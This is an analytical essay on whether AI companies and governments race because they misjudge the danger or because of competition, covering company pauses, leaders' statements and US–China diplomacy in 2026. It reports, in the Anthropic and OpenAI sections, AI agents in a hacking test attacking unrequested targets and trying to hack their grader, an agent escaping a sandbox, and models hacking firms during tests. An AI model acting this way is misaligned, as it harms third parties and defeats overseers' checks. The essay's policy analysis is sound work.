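In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A model is just as dangerous whether or not a rival is close behind, so the new condition makes sense only as a response to competition. If incentives drive the race, we would expect this from a company that sees the danger but won't fall behind by pausing alone.

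In the same month, Anthropic was holding back its first Mythos-class models. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He listed this among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Another was to adopt biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

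Amodei wrote the list in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had reason to choose flattering examples. Keeping a finished model from customers also slows a race less than it might seem to, because the developer can still use the model for its own research.

Amodei's larger change of mind came in September. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making a system behave as its makers intend. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for now wanting slower progress. The first was that since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly through recursive self-improvement, which means using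 AI systems to build more capable ones that then do the same. The second was an attack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei stressed that they had attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet.

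Both of Amodei's reasons are evidence about the danger, and neither is that rivals have become more willing to slow down. By his own account, he changed course because he learned something, which supports the part of the ignorance diagnosis that says beliefs drive behaviour. But he holds that speeding ahead was reasonable in 2023 and stopped being so when the systems changed, so he is not admitting to an earlier mistake.

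At first, the new belief changed what Amodei asked of others more than it changed what Anthropic did. In September he committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, but left slower development to industry-wide and international agreements. Eleven weeks later, he announced the six-week delay, which moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a model, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some senior leaders of its capabilities research, to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after finishing any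 model that is ahead of the field before using it to help develop more capable ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Other facts make the loss look smaller. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that it announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

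Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, though one day's trading cannot show why people bought. According to the same report, METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. As a rough illustration, a company that works twice as fast as last year but loses six weeks still gets about 77 per cent more done.

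The simplest explanation for Anthropic's six-week delay is that competition limits the company's caution without eliminating it. Neither misjudged risk nor incentives alone would predict the delay. Anthropic would have had no reason to wait if it thought the danger negligible, and if competition ruled out any restraint, it would not have given up six weeks just after Google had released a run of new models.

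### OpenAI

OpenAI had the most direct reason to change course, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

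OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Altman had also decided not to take the company public in 2026, telling Fortune that it had too much safety work to do. In the two months after the pause, Google released four new models and Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market. OpenAI might have lost ground anyway, but the timing of the pause put it at a greater disadvantage.

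This comes close to the evidence that the belief test requires. A company got alarming results from its own systems and slowed down, even though its competitors carried on. But the results also changed its incentives. Agents that break into other people's computers expose their maker to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so a company that cared only about itself might have paused too. The pauses were also temporary. They show that bad news can make a company pause for weeks or months, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stop one for good.

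On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

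The two companies gave different reasons for wanting common rules. OpenAI wants to stop careful companies from falling behind careless competitors. Amodei argues, according to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that a single company that ignored safety standards could endanger the public even if most of the others followed them. Good inspections might largely solve OpenAI's problem, if OpenAI would hold back once it knew that its rivals were doing the same. Solving Amodei's problem requires someone with the power to stop the least careful company, and he wants regulators to be able to block both the training and the release of a model.

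### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has become more worried in public and less able to decide what Google does. On 12 September, he endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay within hours of its publication. In October, he told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents were "early warning shots" and that bigger ones could come within a year or two (The News, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). In December 2025, he expected AGI in five to ten years, and he now expects it in two or three (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). He has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the technology seriously.

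But Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him saying "being at the frontier is priority zero". Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to the dates in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Kavukcuoglu attributed much of the gain in quality and speed to recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had given as a reason to slow down. Kavukcuoglu also recognises the danger, since he said that Google would keep people in charge of the process because of the risk of losing control.

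Google has also made sacrifices, though mostly to go faster. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that Google's cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" to free computing power for frontier research. But he also said that Google had taken longer than usual to test Argon, the first of the four models, because of its capabilities. Such a delay costs Google some revenue but doesn't take it out of the race.

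If Hassabis meant what he said in January about supporting a pause that all the other big companies would join, he personally passes the binding test, but Google may not. Hassabis already believes AI is dangerous, and persuading him further would not slow Google down unless Pichai and Kavukcuoglu reached the same conclusion. The ignorance diagnosis depends on the beliefs of whoever allocates the money and the computers.

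Google also shows that a company can know more about the risks than it discloses. According to KTVU, Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, and Google reported this in September only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Rival companies judged the danger without that evidence for about four months.

### xAI and Meta

Musk seems aware of the risk. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he founded xAI the same year. When he launched a new model in July 2025, he said that advanced AI would probably be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Someone who values seeing the technology arrive for its own sake may accept a risk that other people would not. This fits the externality explanation better than a mistake about the odds.

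In September 2026, Musk responded to Amodei's essay by posting "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this surprised the industry, because Musk had pointedly stayed out of its calls for a slowdown earlier that year. The post did not commit his company, now called SpaceXAI, to anything.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is the clearest example of a leader who sees less need for restraint. On a podcast in September 2025, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that the greater risk was investing too little and missing the arrival of superintelligence. On 15 September 2026, three days after the other four companies' leaders had endorsed a slower pace, ETV Bharat reported his view that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and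 security concerns. In August, the company had disclosed that Muse hacked another firm during a security test, and blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access.

So Zuckerberg accepts that a model can be unsafe to release, and Meta has given something up by acting on that belief. He apparently thinks each company can handle the problem alone. If he is wrong, he resembles the racer in the earlier model whose low estimate of the risk draws a better-informed rival into the race. Meta's commercial position does not fully explain his view, because limits on the most capable models would restrict the leading companies first and might give Meta time to catch up. But an executive who expected to overtake the leaders soon, or who disliked regulation in general, would also reject such limits.

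### Are the warnings sincere?

On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official and technology investor, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick for the election season. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by obtaining rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. After Altman's statement in November, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made a similar point by jokingly wishing that someone could do something about the problem.

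Both companies have partly met the challenge. OpenAI paused training within two weeks, and Anthropic delayed its next model. The election theory looks weaker, because the November statements came four weeks after the vote. Amodei had also complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology.

The capture theory is harder to dismiss. Compulsory audits and licensed testers cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little, and could keep a new competitor out. But Amodei also wants the law to stop developers from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. That rule would hurt the companies that rely most on AI for their research. Anthropic is probably one of them, since it says it has already crossed its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up that work, so the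 proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to burden rivals.

Leaders may also support moderate rules for fear of harsher ones. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and cites Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Anthropic also announced its delay 11 days after its stock market debut, when it already had the $81 billion. The leaders may still be sincere about the danger, since a sincere belief can also be convenient, but the convenience makes their statements weaker evidence of what they believe than their pauses are.

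### Do they ask for limits on everyone?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that AI companies were caught in a collective-action problem. The commenter argued that if the companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would be lobbying for slower progress internationally while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. The commenter knew of no such lobbying and concluded that the companies probably did not want development to be much slower.

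By the end of 2026, this argument no longer holds for Anthropic. Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would stop a company from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had improved to match. His September plan also included an attempt to coordinate with China. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. The test predicts this combination for a sincere company in a trap, though critics may see it as hypocrisy. Public essays are only part of a company's lobbying, however. In October, a safety bill that had leaked from Anthropic caused a backlash, and Calvin complained that the company's answer did not address the central issue.

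OpenAI scores lower. Altman was certainly lobbying internationally when he told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But a standard for safeguards does not necessarily slow anyone down, and he and Brockman want companies to keep building smarter systems. Hassabis and Musk have expressed support but have not proposed plans of their own, and Zuckerberg sees no need for one.

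The employees' July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is in some ways stronger evidence than the executives' statements, because its signatories know the systems well, work for competing companies and signed before their employers had endorsed a slowdown. But signing did not require them to give up market share, and many presumably have something to gain from their companies' success.

The test also has a weakness that the commenter did not mention, which is that a company can lobby for limits that fall mainly on others. Amodei wants to keep US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which slow Chinese developers and protect American ones. Support for a rule is the strongest evidence of what a company wants when the rule would burden that company at least as much as its rivals, as the waiting period of 60 to 90 days would.

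### Is it far too little?

Many people who take the warnings at face value think the response is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day waiting period. He calculates that if today's systems were six model generations away from one that nobody could stop, the waiting periods would add 84 days in total.

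Some of Amodei's own figures support the criticism.

| Measure | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some reinforcement learning, August | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period for each new frontier model | 14 days |
| Anthropic's delay to its next training run | At least 6 weeks |
| Waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Time that Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | About 4 months |
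| Usual US lead over Chinese models, according to Amodei | 6 to 12 months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |

The six-week delay is 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks the world could use. The 14-day waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require. He also wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. That lead is a year at most, so even if every US company cooperated, they could slow down by at most a year, the low end of his range, and that would use up their whole lead. By his own reckoning, the plan requires either Chinese cooperation or export controls that lengthen the lead.

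Amodei could reply that Anthropic cannot supply the missing time by stopping alone, because its competitors would continue. Häggström rejects this because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He is among the critics who want the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

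In the model with two builders, if a rival is certain to build, a side should hold back only if its own system would add to the danger or its haste would make the rival less careful. Häggström's argument is strongest if Anthropic's models are a separate hazard or push OpenAI and Google to go faster. Amodei concedes part of the second point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The model leaves out the possibility that a public halt by a leading company might change what its rivals and governments believe. If neither of these effects is large, stopping alone would mostly change which company builds the dangerous system.

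### Is coordination really so hard?

Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis are among the most powerful people in the AI industry, and all have said that AI could be catastrophic. In *An easy coordination problem?*, a short essay published in April, Grace (2026) asks why they cannot simply agree to stop. They are rich and clever and include a former world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. Grace thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police an agreement, and she asks what stops them from talking to the leader of China. She concludes that they are not trying very hard.

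The events of 12 September support her in one way. Within nine hours, all four publicly endorsed a slower pace, which made their positions common knowledge. If uncertainty about each other's positions had been the only obstacle, they could have agreed on a limit soon afterwards. But the voluntary accord that several companies signed at the White House in late September covered internal controls and auditors and did not set a common pace. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman were still proposing that companies agree on a limit.

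Legal and practical obstacles may explain some of the delay. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, and competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. The four men also do not control Meta or the Chinese developers, and Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. But these obstacles cannot explain why the companies have not published a draft agreement for governments to approve. Either the leaders disagree about what they want, or each prefers to wait, which they have a financial reason to do. Quartz notes that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

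### What if they do not want to stop?

Amodei's claim that a halt is undesirable as well as infeasible is another answer to Grace. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. The first reason would no longer apply if authoritarian states verifiably stopped too, but the other two would apply even if everyone stopped at once.

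Amodei's position in these games depends on what "hold back" means. If it means a permanent halt, the game is Deadlock, because he prefers a world in which careful companies continue to one in which everybody stops, and so would turn down a treaty even with perfect inspections. If it means pacing, his position fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because he wants joint restraint but says he is unwilling to hold back much alone. Another participant in the forum discussion made much the same distinction, and thought that most leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety work if competition allowed it, but that few would want a permanent ban, even among those who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

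For Amodei, competition helps to explain the speed of development but not the decision to develop, which depends mainly on his belief that careful developers can make the risks very small. This belief is compatible with his estimate of 25 per cent, because the estimate covers the choices people will actually make, including bad ones. He rejects the idea that AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also says that Anthropic can make other companies safer by setting an example, because they copy practices that attract recruits and customers. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead.

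A person who believes all this is doing what they think will turn out best. They are not trapped by incentives and do not think they are ignorant of the risks, so they would need a reason to reconsider rather than a treaty. This belief also best suits the head of a company that sells AI, which is a reason to examine it more closely but does not make it false. If Mowshowitz and Häggström are right that Anthropic's precautions fall far short of what safety requires, then one of the best-informed people in the industry is misjudging the risks.

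Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Altman and Brockman have said that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Both commitments imply that the speaker would pass the belief test. But neither includes a threshold, such as a test result or a kind of incident, for deciding when it applies. The attack on Hugging Face led Amodei to ask for a slowdown, but he has not said how much worse an incident would have to be to make him stop.

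## Do governments race because they misread the danger or because they fear each other?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so how much the United States can slow down depends on what China does. Each government has to decide how fast to go without knowing what the other is doing or intends to do.

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis published the best-known analysis of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond by arming too, the first state sees this as a sign of hostility, and states that never wanted a race end up in one. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and preparations for the two look alike. A state that waits may then lose, and it cannot show through what it builds that it is peaceful.

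AI may meet both conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence relies on. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he thinks even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. The second condition is harder to dispute. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but AI is hard to count and its capabilities are hard to measure, and the same data centre can train a model to design drugs or to break into power grids.

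Something like the dilemma was visible in November 2026. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a reposted news report. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

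Four days after the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. Washington sees the restrictions as a defence, but Beijing may see them as a stronger rival's attempt to make its advantage permanent. Every chip factory China builds in response will give Washington another reason for restrictions.

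The security dilemma combines the two diagnoses. Each government may be uncertain about the other without having made any mistake, and caution may then lead it to race. As in the stag hunt, each lacks assurance that the other will cooperate.

### What a government can misread

Governments can also be wrong about the technical danger, a rival's intentions or how decisive a lead would be. For example, they might mistake a rival's ordinary industrial policy for a crash programme to build superintelligence. Supporters of racing often assume that the first state to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a large enough advantage to dominate the world completely.

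A government can misjudge the danger of AI, the value of a lead, or its rival without misjudging all three. If it understood that AI might escape control but overestimated the value of a lead, more safety tests might not change its policy, but a sober military analysis might. If it was wrong only about its rival, it would need inspections or good intelligence to correct the mistake.

### The United States

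The Trump administration has called AI a race and promised to win it. Its 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in the title and declared it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it. In September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same month, he told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology and again dismissed concerns about it as a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

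But Trump has also acknowledged some danger. On 29 September, he signed the voluntary White House accord with several AI companies. In November, he told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed to be managed very carefully. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that in the same speech he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

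Fear of China cannot fully explain that last position. A government that raced only because it feared its rival should welcome an international rule that reliably restrained both sides. Trump may expect China to cheat, which would be a problem of assurance. Or he may think the danger is too small to justify any rule, or expect to win and see no reason to stop racing. He has said that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". In the model with two builders, a side that confident of winning rejects even an enforceable treaty if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is low.

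American chip policy does not suggest that the government is convinced a small lead would decide the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most decisions about advanced AI. A state racing in this sense would avoid restraining its own companies and try to slow its competitors. The Trump administration has done the first more consistently than the second. It lets China buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence, and Trump has suggested allowing sales of the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. The sales might also be an attempt to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, or a concession to Nvidia and to Beijing in trade talks.

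### China

Chinese leaders speak about loss of control more readily than Trump does. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said that the US and China had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for closer coordination against safety risks.

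These statements show that China's top leaders discuss the danger, but not how seriously Xi takes it. "Human control" could refer to systems that might escape their makers, to autonomous weapons, or to a ruling party's wish to control any powerful technology. China also gave up little by making the statements. When the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September, neither China nor the United States endorsed the idea.

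Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi's remarks sound quite different. Trump may have misread Xi, or may have attributed to China the position he wanted it to hold. Trump may also have been roughly right about policy, since neither leader has accepted a binding limit.

### What the two governments have agreed

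The September summit produced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

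After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced one substantive result: Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be allowed to take major military actions without human involvement. He insisted the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for supremacy. In its own account, China promised more cooperation on AI but left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

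These agreements address some of the ways fear could lead to war. If an AI system that had escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese bank, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). None of the announced measures limits the speed of development or lets either government check what the other is training, so they provide little of the assurance that players in a stag hunt need to cooperate.

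Sharing test methods could eventually do more. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same test on their own models and both found that the models tried to escape, each government would have evidence of the danger from people it trusted, and would know that the other had similar evidence.

### Must a state race if it cannot bear to lose?

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay gives the best-known argument for racing. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, thinks China could still get it first, and fears that an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent. He concludes that "the free world's very survival" is at stake.

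He counts the risk of losing control as a reason to get ahead. A country with a "healthy lead", he argues, could use part of it for safety work at the most dangerous moment, while a country only just in front could not spare the time. Once ahead, the United States could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that somebody can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it alone can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends heavily on who that is, and that some other state is racing or probably will. They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be a bad bet for the likely winner, because it raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe.

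One of these is preventive war, which follows from the same belief that makes racing attractive. If losing would be intolerable for the United States, it would be intolerable for China too. A Chinese official who accepted Aschenbrenner's reasoning would have a motive to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeded, especially if Washington could not credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate China. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over software that looked harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

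Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner therefore has to assume more than an American victory. He also has to assume that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it with acceptable losses. The United States would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign of that in an administration that seeks "global AI dominance", and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

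Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the assumption that a lead would be decisive. Without a decisive advantage, they note, losing would be much less frightening, because the other nations could jointly resist the winner and might catch up. Espionage could also wipe out a lead quickly. But nobody has observed a superintelligent system, so neither side can cite an example. A cautious government might reasonably plan for the possibility that Aschenbrenner is right about the advantage, even if it thought that unlikely.

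His point about having time to spare is also somewhat persuasive. A government that is far ahead can accept a safety delay that one under pressure might refuse. But a rival can see only the effort to get ahead, and cannot know that the leader means to slow down later.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018, philosopher Stephen Cave and researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. Such talk makes caution look like surrender at home and makes a country's plans look threatening abroad, so it can lead countries to start racing.

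Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not obviously speak or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. In 2024, by contrast, a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

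Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the idea that regulation would help China. In August 2026, Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some people who promote this idea probably believe it. Others may be exaggerating the threat, as some American politicians and military officers did in the late 1950s over a supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

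A sceptic can reply that China's efforts are real. Chinese companies' models are not far behind American ones (6 to 12 months, by Amodei's estimate), and the country is developing its own advanced chips. Officials would not mention a secret state programme in speeches, so their silence proves little. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Even without a national plan, Chinese companies could build a dangerous system if they compete hard enough for customers.

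The argument for racing assumes that China would race whatever the United States did. The sceptic is right that Chinese laboratories would still exist if the United States held back, but this does not show that China would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on China's plans being uncertain and at least partly a response to American behaviour, and there is little evidence that they are such a response. Nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to a serious American offer to slow down together, because Washington has not made one.

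Some precautions make sense whatever China intends. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share solutions for keeping AI under control, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while continuing to compete in everything else. The comparison is weaker for research that also makes AI more useful, because sharing it would help the rival compete.

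### Could officials accept the risk knowingly?

Officials could also understand the danger well and still decide to take the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People who used it thought losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind unacceptable.

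Such an official might not race against a rival that had stopped. Suppose the payoffs for winning and catastrophe are the same as in the earlier model, but the official considers defeat exactly as bad as catastrophe and puts the risk at 20 per cent. They should still hold back if they are at least 80 per cent sure that the rival will too. It is hard to be that sure of a secretive adversary, so in practice the official would probably race.

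Telling this person more about the danger would do little to change their mind. Learning that a lead would not be decisive might change it, because "defeat" might then mean a few years of lower exports rather than foreign rule. If they were right about what defeat meant and preferred a risk of death to domination, there would be no factual error to correct.

The gamble would also affect the roughly four-fifths of the world's population who live outside the United States and China. They have no part in it and would gain little from either country's victory, but they would suffer in a global catastrophe too. This may help explain why smaller states asked for binding safety measures that the two leaders in AI did not endorse.

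However, the passage from Hendrycks and colleagues describes what officials might do, not what any official has decided. Rendall and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, that without concrete evidence policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They note that this complacency has one advantage, since a government that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war to stop a rival from building it.

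### What official statements reveal

Of the three possible misreadings, the technical danger has the most direct evidence, and most of that concerns Trump. The word "hoax" is hard to reconcile with expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no further safeguards. With practical safeguards, their estimate was no higher than 10 per cent. The survey counted either a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as a catastrophe, so we can infer little from these figures about the risk of extinction. They are also averages of personal judgements, which could be wrong.

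Even so, Trump may not believe everything he says. He called concerns about AI a hoax in September, signed an accord about them a week later, and told an audience in November that AI needed very careful management. A president who privately feared AI might still call the danger a hoax to keep investors calm or to resist new laws. His government's spending is harder to dismiss as rhetoric. The US centre for AI testing and standards receives about 10 million dollars a year, roughly one-eighth of its British equivalent's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A government might spend so little because it considers the danger minor, or because it would rather not have official evidence of it.

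Britain's government has reached a different view. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the country's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026), a reposted Reuters report.

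Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. According to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the compact would ensure that people can intervene in AI systems, require transparency, have independent bodies verify safeguards, and spread the benefits of AI while managing its risks. He admitted that waiting until the summit would be too slow.

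Britain has both better information about the danger and weaker incentives to race. Either would make a government more cautious, so better information alone may not explain why Britain worries more. It spends more on testing, and Burnham has referred directly to the results. It is also not competing with China for first place, so it would give up less under a global pact and might gain influence over systems that foreign companies control.

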